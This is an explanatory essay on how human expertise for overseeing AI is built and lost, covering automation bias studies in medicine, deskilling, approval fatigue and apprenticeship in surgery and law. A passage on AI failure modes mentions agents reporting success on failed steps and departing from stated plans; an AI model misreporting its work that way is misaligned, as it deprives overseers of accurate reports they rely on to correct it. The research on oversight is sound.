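# How human expertise for overseeing AI systems is sustained over time

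## What does overseeing an AI system require a person to know?

Human oversight of AI means monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an AI system, while it runs or afterwards. A radiologist does this when she rereads a scan that software has marked up, and so does a programmer who approves or rejects code written by an AI system. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Overseers can be ordinary users of the system, professional reviewers or outside auditors.

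Most of today's overseers learned their field by doing its work. Radiologists read scans for years, and programmers wrote and repaired code by hand. AI systems now do much of that work, so it is no longer clear how current overseers will keep their knowledge or how their successors will get it. The answers depend on what that knowledge consists of.

### Three tasks and the knowledge they take

Supervising a system as it works means watching what it does and stepping in before it does damage. This is harder with AI agents, which are programs that carry out a long series of steps, such as editing files and running commands, without a person directing each one. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the supervisor has to keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan, how far it has got and what it has already done. Whenever the agent asks permission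 for a step, she has to judge the request as an expert in the task would. Users who face many such requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

People review an AI system's output after it has been produced, often without time pressure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that highlights suspect regions on a head scan and estimates the probability of a bleed. The radiologist reads the scan herself and overrides the software where she thinks it is wrong. She relies mainly on domain expertise, meaning skilled knowledge of the field the AI system works in, as distinct from knowledge of AI.

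An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system or its developer, against stated criteria, by someone independent of the developer. The auditor examines many cases, along with the tests and procedures behind them. Some hospital staff do related work internally. In the same example, a clinical safety officer watches for drift (a change in the software's performance over time), and a committee can restrict the software to certain groups of patients. Domain expertise still matters in an audit, because an auditor who cannot read a head scan can count how often radiologists overrode the software but cannot tell whether they were right.

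All three tasks also require knowledge of how AI systems fail. A language model can invent a fact and present it confidently. An agent can call a tool that does not exist or report success on a step that failed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study of how to build interfaces for overseers, notes that the job usually goes either to domain experts or to "oversight experts" trained to spot such failures. It is doubtful how well oversight experts can do the job alone. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on the training of dentists, distinguishes a general understanding of AI from the ability to appraise a particular output. Its criteria for appraisal include the dentist's own independent reasoning about the patient, which a course on AI does not teach.

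Finally, an overseer needs to know the specific setting, such as a hospital's patients, a client's plans, or how a company's software fits together. Software practitioners interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) described judgment based on this kind of knowledge as scarce. One recounted a project in which AI-generated changes piled up for months without enough capacity to review them. Flaws in the overall design of a substantial feature eventually became visible, and the team had to discard the feature and rebuild it.

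When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, they found that describing the oversight thoroughly required people with domain, technical and governance expertise. This finding comes from the researchers' experience with their own template, not from a controlled test, but it fits the other accounts. Overseers also need more than knowledge. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), give four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, "epistemic access" (knowing what to do and when), self-control and fitting intentions. An expert without the authority to stop the system does not meet the first condition.

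### A contract with a clause missing

Domain expertise helps an overseer notice what an AI system's output leaves out. In a hypothetical case, a company hires a freelance programmer to write its stock-control software, and the company's lawyer asks an AI system to draft the contract. The draft covers the fee, deadlines, confidentiality, liability and termination, and every sentence in it is sound, but no clause transfers the copyright. In many legal systems the freelancer then keeps the copyright, even though the company has paid for the work. The company may find this out only when it tries to sell the business and the buyer's lawyers ask who owns the software.

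Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong, and the cues have to be available to her before she can notice and interpret them. A wrong fee is a visible cue in the draft, but the lawyer can detect a missing clause only by comparing the draft with what she knows agreements with freelancers normally contain. To decide whether the omission is a mistake, she must also know what the clause is for and whether this client agreed to leave the copyright with the programmer in return for a lower fee.

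A checklist would catch this omission, and a second AI system might well catch it too. A checklist is less likely to catch the absence of a clause that only this deal needs. Suppose the company's owner plans to sell it next year and mentioned this to the lawyer over lunch. The contract should then let the company transfer its rights to a buyer without the programmer's consent. But nobody told the AI system about the sale, and nothing in the draft would prompt a reviewer who didn't know the company to ask about it.

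Readers without the expertise tend to judge by appearances. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an AI system's answer was accurate. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on AI in university mathematics, cites an older finding that undergraduates could do poorly at deciding whether a purported proof was valid because they went by its format and symbols instead of its logic. It also reports that people judge their own comprehension badly, and that the least competent judge it worst. A reader who has never heard of a copyright transfer therefore thinks the draft looks complete instead of feeling unsure about it.

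A lawyer who knows about the clause may still not notice that it is missing. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The lawyer may approve the draft despite having an email on file in which the client insists on owning the software. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises earlier research, which found that people follow an automated aid's bad advice and also miss problems it fails to flag. Experts do so too, and training or instructions have not prevented it. The paper therefore distinguishes a reviewer who defers to the machine from one whose competence has decayed. Either may approve the defective contract, but only the second needs to relearn contract law.

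### How expertise forms and drains away

Some of what the lawyer knows is in textbooks. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words and mostly learn by working beside someone who has it. An engineer at Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, described something close to this in interviews for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). He had "a lot of intrinsic information" about how his team's code worked, and he preferred to do the job himself rather than try to write it all into a prompt. He could presumably have written down some of that information, and only the part he couldn't was tacit.

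Skill formation is the process of learning a skill for the first time. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) describes how medical trainees do this by taking on progressively harder cases with more and more autonomy, under supervision. AI can cause deskilling, which is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, or never-skilling, which is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. Natali and colleagues call a process closely related to never-skilling "upskilling inhibition". Someone who has lost a skill may remember having had it, which gives them a point of comparison that someone who never formed the skill lacks.

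Never-skilling is mainly a danger for trainees, but it may also affect experienced practitioners. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that expertise is uneven within one person, so a doctor with long general experience can be close to a beginner when she meets a condition for which she has hardly any mental pattern. Natali and colleagues caution that the evidence on all this is limited, partly because tacit knowledge, which is among the things most likely to suffer, is very hard to measure.

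A profession's expertise behaves like a stock that grows as trainees become competent and shrinks through retirement and disuse. Gan and Gan apply the same accounting to a single organisation, where future capacity equals the current capacity that survives plus whatever practice and training have newly taken effect. Because training takes effect only after a delay, the organisation needs spare capacity at the start. If a tenth of the stock disappears each period and new training counts only from the fourth, an organisation that must never fall below 1 unit of capability has to start with 1.372, because the stock shrinks by a tenth three times before any new training counts (1.372 × 0.9³ ≈ 1). An employer who starts training only when a shortage appears will stay short until that training is complete. Losing experienced people can also reduce the number of new ones, since experienced people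 do the teaching. *The generative paradox* (2026) calls the result the "capability-stock paradox", in which acts of delegation that each make sense locally can add up to a shortage of people able to supervise AI-supported work or to train successors.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The argument that automation undermines the people who supervise it is more than forty years old. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. It describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible, leaving the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

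Taking over from an automated system requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may perform like an inexperienced operator. Operators also take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than an ordinary day does.

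Diagnosis depends on knowledge that people retrieve efficiently only if they use it often, Bainbridge argued, and this knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. People retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Former manual operators monitored the automated systems of her day, and she reported some concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators, without that practice, could not be expected to have. A plant can therefore look safe for as long as its first overseers stay in their jobs. She offered no measurements to support this concern.

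An operator at the controls also keeps an up-to-date mental picture of what the process is doing. Manual operators might come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to build that picture, but someone who has to take over suddenly does not have it.

Bainbridge also found two obstacles to monitoring. First, laboratory studies of vigilance showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. The second obstacle is logical, because the company installed the computer to decide better or faster than the operator, yet asks the operator to confirm that its decisions are correct. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable at some general level.

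She recommended regular periods of hands-on control, or simulator practice where that was impossible. Operators get the least practice with the systems that fail least, so the most successful automation may need the most spending on training. Gan and Gan have since modelled an organisation that has little incentive to pay for that training. The better its automated checker, the fewer additional errors extra human skill catches while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their illustration, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors on normal days, and the one with the weakest catches 86.8 percent. When the checker first fails, they catch 21.5 percent and 75.0 percent respectively. These figures follow from assumptions Gan and Gan chose, and nobody has observed them in a workplace.

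Not all of Bainbridge's argument applies to overseeing AI. The operators she described had seconds or minutes to respond, and she noted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A lawyer with a free morning to review a draft contract does not have to keep track of a changing process, as a chemical plant operator does. Bainbridge's points about vigilance and keeping a running picture of the system apply best to people supervising AI agents as they work, while her point about skills fading with disuse applies equally to reviewers and auditors.

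### The paradox of supervision

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code, its programming agent. Respondents said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, and the rest needed a person's attention. People also had more to review at each check, because the longest run of actions that Claude took without human input rose on average from 9.8 to 21.2 between February and August.

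The report, published that December, calls this difficulty the "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may weaken. One interviewee worried less about losing the ability to work alone than about losing the ability to use AI safely. Others missed what they used to learn while fixing hard faults by hand, when they would read a lot of code that turned out to be irrelevant to the fault but showed them how the system worked. A senior engineer said he mostly used Claude where he already knew what the answer should look like, an ability he had gained by doing the work "the hard way". He said he would be more worried if he were early in his career. His position closely resembles that of Bainbridge's former manual operators. Some staff now occasionally solve problems without Claude to maintain their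 skills.

Other staff disputed the worry. One said that Claude still made him think problems through and that testing ideas faster had sped up his learning. Another agreed that his skills were fading but said that he no longer needed them and that they could come back if he did. A third rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that programming will return to what it was. Several compared the change to earlier ones, when programmers stopped managing a computer's memory by hand and moved on to larger questions, but one of them added that most engineers had lost their deep understanding of memory in the process.

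The reply that skills can come back is the weakest of these, because a reviewer needs them when faulty code arrives. The objection to "getting rusty" is harder to answer. If checking AI-written code comes to depend on knowing what the software is for and how its parts should fit together, fluency in writing individual lines may matter as little as memory management does now. But most of the engineers who made this argument learned to program before Claude could do it for them, and they cannot easily tell how much their judgment depends on that experience.

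Anthropic acknowledges that the study provides only limited evidence. The respondents were employees describing their own employer's product, and their answers were not anonymous. About half had answered a general post on internal message channels, and the interviewees were the first 53 to reply, so people with strong views are probably over-represented. Respondents also had to recall their habits from a year earlier. The most capable models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which later models have surpassed. Anthropic also doubts that the findings generalise to other organisations. It describes its engineers as divided but doesn't report how many held each view, and it did not test whether they could still find the fault in a piece of faulty code.

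## Do experts catch more AI errors than non-experts?

Medical researchers have for several years run the kind of test that Anthropic's study lacked, showing doctors AI advice that the researchers know is wrong and counting how often the doctors accept it. In experiments that compare doctors by experience, the more experienced ones usually accept less of the bad advice, but they still accept a lot of it. In some studies of who gains most from working with AI, years of experience made no visible difference.

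### Wrong advice on scans

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists graded each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images, and saw a suggested grade that was falsely presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

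*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, once with AI markings and once without. Some of the markings were on harmless variations in anatomy. Both experiments compared readers at three levels of experience.

| Readers | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Same scans rated clear, false AI marking |
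|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The three experience groups graded mammograms almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers got more than twice as many right as the inexperienced readers, but still got over half wrong. The brain-scan result is more favorable to experts, since false markings did not influence them at all, but it is based on 30 ratings per group.

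*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the mammogram study as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying its figures to hospitals. The radiologists were responding to a pretend AI product that was wrong on 30 percent of the images after the first ten. The ranking of the three groups is probably more reliable than the size of their drops in accuracy.

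### Why experience disappears from some results

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring et al., 2024) studied 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without a real AI system. For each of 15 diagnostic tasks, such as spotting fluid around the lung, the radiologists estimated a probability from 0 to 100. The study measured the benefit of AI by how much closer it brought these estimates to the truth.

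Individual results ranged from 1.3 points worse with AI to 1.4 points better. Years of experience did not predict who would benefit, nor did specialising in chest imaging or having used AI tools before. When the researchers used all three traits together to predict which radiologists would gain more, that group improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09.

Yu and colleagues measured how much radiologists' performance changed with AI, so this finding doesn't contradict the mammogram study. Two radiologists can improve by the same amount while one remains much better than the other. That is roughly what happened, since those who read X-rays well alone also tended to read them well with AI. The better overseers could therefore be identified by testing them, but not by their years in the job.

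Bad advice was also rare in this study. The AI's prediction was within 20 points of the truth in 176,130 data points and more than 80 points off in 371. In those 371 cases, the radiologists' own error grew by almost 17 points on average. If experienced radiologists resisted such predictions better, it would barely affect the overall average.

Suppose the AI is wrong on 2 images in 100 and readers behave as they did in the mammogram experiment. Very experienced readers would grade 81.6 percent of images correctly and inexperienced ones 78.5 percent, a gap of about 3 points. If the AI were wrong on 30 in 100, the gap would be 9.5 points. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy with a good AI system could easily decide that experience was hardly worth paying for.

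Two other results show how heavily findings depend on what researchers compare. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found practically no correlation (−0.08) between the experience of 61 dermatologists and how much they gained when the AI explained its predictions. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, which pooled earlier studies, looked at doctors' accuracy with AI rather than their gains from it. Seniority had no clear effect until the analysts adjusted for the type of scan, and then junior doctors did worse. Because the difference appeared only after that adjustment, it is weaker evidence of an advantage for senior doctors than a difference in the raw results would be.

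Some of the disagreement between studies may be real. Yu and colleagues note that earlier research linked experience to the effect of AI, and suggest that their larger, more varied sample could explain why their results differ. The study of 27 radiologists had few people in each of its three groups.

### Doctors and language models

A language model can explain its answer persuasively even when the answer is wrong. In August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its answers in plain language. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was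 wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students, who had studied medicine but hardly practised it, deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did. The department's account gives no figures for physicians or medical students.

Physicians did less well in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants chose to consult the model.

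All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They still made many errors, and because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show whether the course helped. A later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested accuracy warnings as a remedy and found a gain of 7.6 points.

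In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases, the physician began with the right answer and the AI system gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (64.6 percent). They kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one of the sources supported the AI system's answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought none did.

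The physicians judged the citations after seeing the answer, so the citations did not necessarily cause the mistakes. A physician already half convinced by the answer may have taken a vague source as support for it. Either way, checking the sources did not protect these physicians, although people generally advise users of such systems to do so.

### Rejecting good advice

Judging overseers also requires counting the good advice they reject, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who started with a wrong answer and then saw a correct one switched to it only 64.3 percent of the time. Medical Economics describes research on "algorithm aversion", the habit of overriding automated advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and reports that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

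Experts rating teaching videos were similarly reluctant to change their ratings. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI judge's ratings and asked the experts how far they agreed with it. The experts agreed less with the planted errors than with sound ratings, and they detected 29 percent of errors that were 2 points off and 55 percent of those that were 4 points off. But they seldom revised their own ratings, whether the AI output was correct (17 percent of the time) or wrong (21 percent). This was the right response to the planted errors, but it also meant that the experts got little from the AI judge when it could have helped them.

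This is one reason adding a person does not automatically improve the result. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. They caution that most of the experiments in the largest synthesis predate today's language models, and that many used simple classifiers.

### What the expert brings to the check

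People's ability to catch AI errors seems to depend largely on having an answer of their own. In Xu's experiment, both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI recommendation before forming a view, and the effect on physicians was particularly strong when the recommendation included a language model's explanation. An experienced doctor who has already thought of eczema will notice if the AI system suggests a fungal infection instead, but a beginner with no diagnosis in mind has nothing to compare the suggestion with. Still, the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered first, and they gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI system was wrong.

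Experts can also check an explanation against their own knowledge. Xu says that for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". According to older research summarised in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026), experts differ from novices in that they organise knowledge around patterns that connect surface features with causes, and they recognise those patterns quickly. A dermatologist can therefore notice when a well-written explanation is medically odd.

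Knowing how a system fails also helps people catch its errors. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth recalls the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator showed a valve as closed when it had stuck open. He argues that good supervisors know instruments can mislead and notice when the readings do not fit together. He worries that language models make people less suspicious, because their hedged, thoughtful-sounding prose gives the impression that something inside the model is already checking the work.

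Experts may be worst at catching an AI system's errors when the system leaves something out. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham tracked the eyes of ten mammography readers as they read the same cases first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 to 39 percent, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at those images slightly less closely. But they correctly cleared 39 percent of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, up from 21 percent when they read alone. Readers can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but they have no cue to look for a cancer the tool missed.

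The Nottingham study was a pilot and did not compare readers by experience. Yu and colleagues found the reverse pattern on chest X-rays, where AI predictions that were too high did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. Their system gave a probability for every condition, so radiologists could see and question even a low estimate. The Nottingham tool displayed no output where it found nothing. This difference in display might explain the opposite results, but neither study tested it.

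### Experts just outside their field

Many overseers will be experts in something close to the task rather than the task itself. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experts are especially likely to over-rely on AI in such cases, and give the example of an experienced software developer who uses an AI agent to write code in a language new to him. Suppose he knows Python and the agent writes in C. He can follow the program's logic and judge whether it does what the customer wants. But Python frees unused memory automatically and C does not, so he may not notice that the program never frees the memory it uses. If the logic looks right to him, he may also become more confident about the parts of the code he can't judge.

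Medical evidence is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI output. Yet the doctors whose performance held steady in Xu's experiment were primary care physicians, not dermatologists. They see rashes regularly, though, so skin disease may be close to their daily work.

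### Time pressure and approval fatigue

Expertise helps only if the overseer uses it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output gets harder to verify independently. A short deadline leaves less time to check the output, so it should also increase deference, among experts as well as beginners. This is an inference, since none of the experiments described here varied the time available. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, which is more than many clinics would allow.

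Repeated approvals also reduce reviewers' attention. In a hypothetical example, a senior engineer recognises 90 percent of an AI agent's harmful requests when she reads them properly, and a junior engineer recognises 50 percent. By the end of a long week, the senior reads only every second request and approves the rest unread, while the junior, who is new to the job, reads them all. The senior now catches 45 percent of the harmful requests and the junior 50 percent. For any reviewer, the share of harmful requests caught is the share read multiplied by the share recognised when read, so greater skill does not help with requests that go unread.

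Experienced programmers do take such shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks of individual parts). Both habits save time and are often reasonable, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or when nobody wrote a test for the part that broke.

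There is also some evidence that oversight itself is tiring. Hallsworth describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers who use AI, in which a high degree of oversight was associated with 12 percent more mental fatigue. Productivity appeared to decline when people used four or more AI tools at once. The data were self-reported, and Hallsworth does not say whether experts tired more slowly than others.

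### From single cases to long agent runs

Almost all of these experiments used a single image, question or written case with the AI system's answer beside it, but an agent's mistake can be spread over many steps. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up its payment software. Early on, the agent removes a check for duplicate payments as redundant, and 20 later steps build sensibly on that change. A reviewer who looks only at the last of these steps will find nothing wrong with it. To catch the mistake, she has to remember the early step and know why somebody added the check.

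Experience could matter more for reviewing a long agent run than for reading a single scan, because the reviewer needs to know so much about the software, or it could matter less, because even an expert loses track. None of the experiments described here compared senior and junior people over a long agent run, and none tested lawyers. The evidence on programmers comes from observing how they work, and it does not establish how many errors their experience would have caught.

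The researchers also planted mistakes that they themselves could recognise. More capable systems may make fewer and subtler mistakes, and some may produce work that no expert can judge. The 30 to 50 percent error rates in the mammogram experiment and the Pakistani trial are probably also unrepresentative of everyday use, where an overseer may go for weeks without seeing a serious error and not expect one.

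Finally, the doctors were not randomly assigned to levels of experience, and those with decades in the profession may be a selected group because less capable doctors may have left. Most of them also learned to work without AI, much as Bainbridge's former manual operators learned to work without automation, so the results may not apply to doctors who train alongside AI.

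## How do people become expert through junior work?

The experienced doctors in these experiments had learned mostly by treating patients. Matt Beane, who studies workplace learning at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes how people usually learn this way in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020). The learner watches an expert, helps with the easier parts of the work, and then moves on to harder and riskier parts under close supervision. Many professions organize their junior roles this way, so that people new to the profession learn while doing its simpler work.

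### From a first task to responsibility

A trainee lawyer might begin by filling in a standard contract with the names, the dates and a description of the work. Because the contract is real, her supervisor has a reason to read it closely. He reads it before the client does, so a mistake takes up half an hour of his time but does not affect the client. He tells her that her description is so vague that nobody could prove the work was unfinished. She would not have found that fault alone, because the draft looked fine to her.

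Next she adapts an old contract to a new deal and has to decide which clauses to keep. Beane argues that people acquire skills by struggling near the limit of their ability and recovering from mistakes with limited help, so it helps if her supervisor lets her try before he corrects her. Eventually she signs off on contracts that nobody reads after her, and she has to settle the doubts she used to leave to her supervisor.

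Supervisors can also split a single job by risk. Guo, Elharake and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators*, timed trainees in 59 lung operations at an Ohio hospital. When the team cut a ligament that tethers the lung, senior trainees did 42 percent of the work, measured by the time instruments were in use. When the team freed the pulmonary artery, where a slip can cause dangerous bleeding, they did 14 percent. Seventh-year trainees did 17 percent of the artery work, and sixth-year trainees did 3 percent.

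### Can practice happen away from the job?

In the classic explanation of why juniors need seniors, the philosopher Michael Polanyi held that an art nobody can specify in detail "can be passed on only by example from master to apprentice" (quoted in Ide, 2026, *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*). The apprentice picks up rules that the master does not know he follows. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who can see that a result looks too clean but cannot fully say why.

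The sociologist Harry Collins found support for this view in the 1970s, when he studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. Collins later pointed out that some tacit knowledge is merely unwritten, because the people who have it never had a reason to explain it or did not realise that others lacked it. Better documentation could replace some, but not all, of what juniors now learn by sitting next to someone.

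Polanyi and Collins explain why a learner needs access to an expert, but they leave open whether the two must be doing paid work at the time. Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger came close to saying that they must in *Situated Learning* (1991), which describes learning as gradually joining a group of practitioners, starting with real but marginal tasks. Apprentice tailors in Liberia learned to finish garments before they learned to sew them, and to sew before they learned to cut. Unlike a bad hem, which a tailor can unpick, a bad cut wastes the cloth. The book also describes supermarket butchers' apprentices who learned little of the trade while working at a wrapping machine from which they couldn't see the butchers cutting.

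The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that people become expert mainly through "deliberate practice", meaning exercises that a teacher designs to improve a particular part of a performance, with immediate feedback and many repetitions. He and two colleagues reported in 1993 that the best violinists at a Berlin music academy had spent more hours practising alone than the less accomplished ones. They distinguished this practice from paid work, where people have to perform reliably and so stick to methods they already trust. On this view, a job is a poor place to learn because the employer wants the immediate task done well.

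Music suits Ericsson's account unusually well because the piece is fixed, a teacher can hear mistakes, and a wrong note in practice hurts nobody. A contract or a diagnosis depends more on facts about a particular client or patient, which are hard to put into an exercise. But this is a difference of degree, since a law teacher could build exercises from old files.

Ide cites a natural experiment at a Fortune 500 company that closed offices and later ordered staff back. Younger software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. The finding supports Polanyi's view that being close to an expert is valuable. It cannot settle Ericsson's dispute with Lave and Wenger, because all the engineers were learning on the job.

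### Ten years of surgical training

The stages of surgical training are unusually well documented. In the United Kingdom, doctors who want to become orthopaedic surgeons first work for two years after medical school as foundation doctors, moving between specialties. They then do two years of core surgical training and sit the membership examination of the surgical royal colleges. Those who win a place spend six more years in specialty training, known as ST3 to ST8, and take a fellowship examination towards the end. They must finish this training before they can get the certificate that qualifies them for a permanent senior post.

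She records her operations in a national logbook, along with how closely a trainer supervised each one. According to *Operative experience in paediatric orthopaedics in UK trainees*, the 884 trainees who finished between 2018 and the start of 2024 had logged a median of 2,165 operations over the six specialty years, or about seven a week. These totals can include operations at which the trainee only assisted. The median fell from 2,382 for those who finished in 2018 to 2,184 for those who finished in 2020.

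Trainees can perform enough operations in total but too few of particular kinds. *Operative Case Volumes and Variation for General Surgery Training* examined a five-year, two-level programme in East, Central and Southern Africa. Eighty percent of trainees at the first level reached the guideline minimum of 200 operations, but many fell short on particular procedures. Trainees can also get less practice with a technique when their profession changes its methods. *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* reports that American doctors completing their obstetrics training in 2018 had taken part in an average of 7.0 forceps deliveries, compared with 4.7 for those finishing in 2024. A newly qualified obstetrician may therefore have to judge when forceps are the right choice after using them only a few times.

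### When surgeons stopped needing the trainee's hands

Beane's best-known research concerns surgical robots, which made the trainee's help in an operation optional. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he spent two years comparing robotic with open surgery at five hospitals, then interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) reports that the fieldwork covered 94 operations and 478 hours. The interviewees included senior surgeons, trainees they considered high-performing, and trainees they considered average.

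In open surgery, the senior surgeon needed a resident, a doctor training in the specialty, to work inside the patient with them for most of the operation. With the da Vinci robot, a single surgeon controls four arms from a console about 15 feet from the patient. The robot makes no decisions of its own, but the surgeon no longer needed a resident to help operate, so residents either stood at the bedside removing smoke and fluid or sat at a second console and watched.

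Beane describes a resident who would be lucky to operate for 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure. The senior surgeon knew that she needed practice, but also that she would be slower and make more mistakes. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), Beane said that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice".

The practice was also worse. Beane's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (2018) describes surgeons who gave residents a stream of very public comments and took control away from them from time to time. In open surgery, a resident who struggled with one step was still working, but at the console she lost control completely and sat, as one resident put it, "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap".

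Most residents never became good at robotic surgery, though all were legally entitled to perform it once they finished. InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*, citing an interview Beane gave to Wired, reports that he thought at most one in five residents at leading institutions succeeded. Those who did used methods that broke the norms of medical training. Beane calls these methods "shadow learning".

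Some trainee surgeons specialised early, seeking out robotic work in medical school through research projects or mentors and neglecting their general training. This is risky because when a robotic operation goes badly, for instance when the surgeon nicks a vein, the team may have to remove the robot and switch to open surgery. A surgeon who has done little open surgery is poorly prepared for that.

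Others practiced on simulators and watched recorded operations. One resident watched an hour-long video about 200 times. Many of the public videos showed model procedures in which nothing went wrong. The simulator often ran only on the real console, so residents had to stay into the evening to use it, when the operating room was empty. Simulator practice taught them to handle the controls, which could persuade a senior surgeon to give them more time at the console. But some surgeons told Beane that the simulator had too few examples of compounding errors, and a surgeon has to be able to recover from a small mistake.

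The remaining method was to operate with little supervision, often against hospital policy. Some residents worked for star surgeons who ran several operations at once and came in only for the hardest part of each. Others rotated from elite hospitals to places where the senior surgeons had less experience with the robot, were less able to spot flaws in a resident's work, and sometimes asked the resident for advice. These residents told Beane they were often nervous. He thinks they learned through the struggle, but their patients had less protection from their mistakes than hospital policy intended.

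Surgeons gave more console time to residents who could already operate well, so residents who did well early got more practice and the others got less. Someone assessing a hospital by its best trainees could easily miss this problem.

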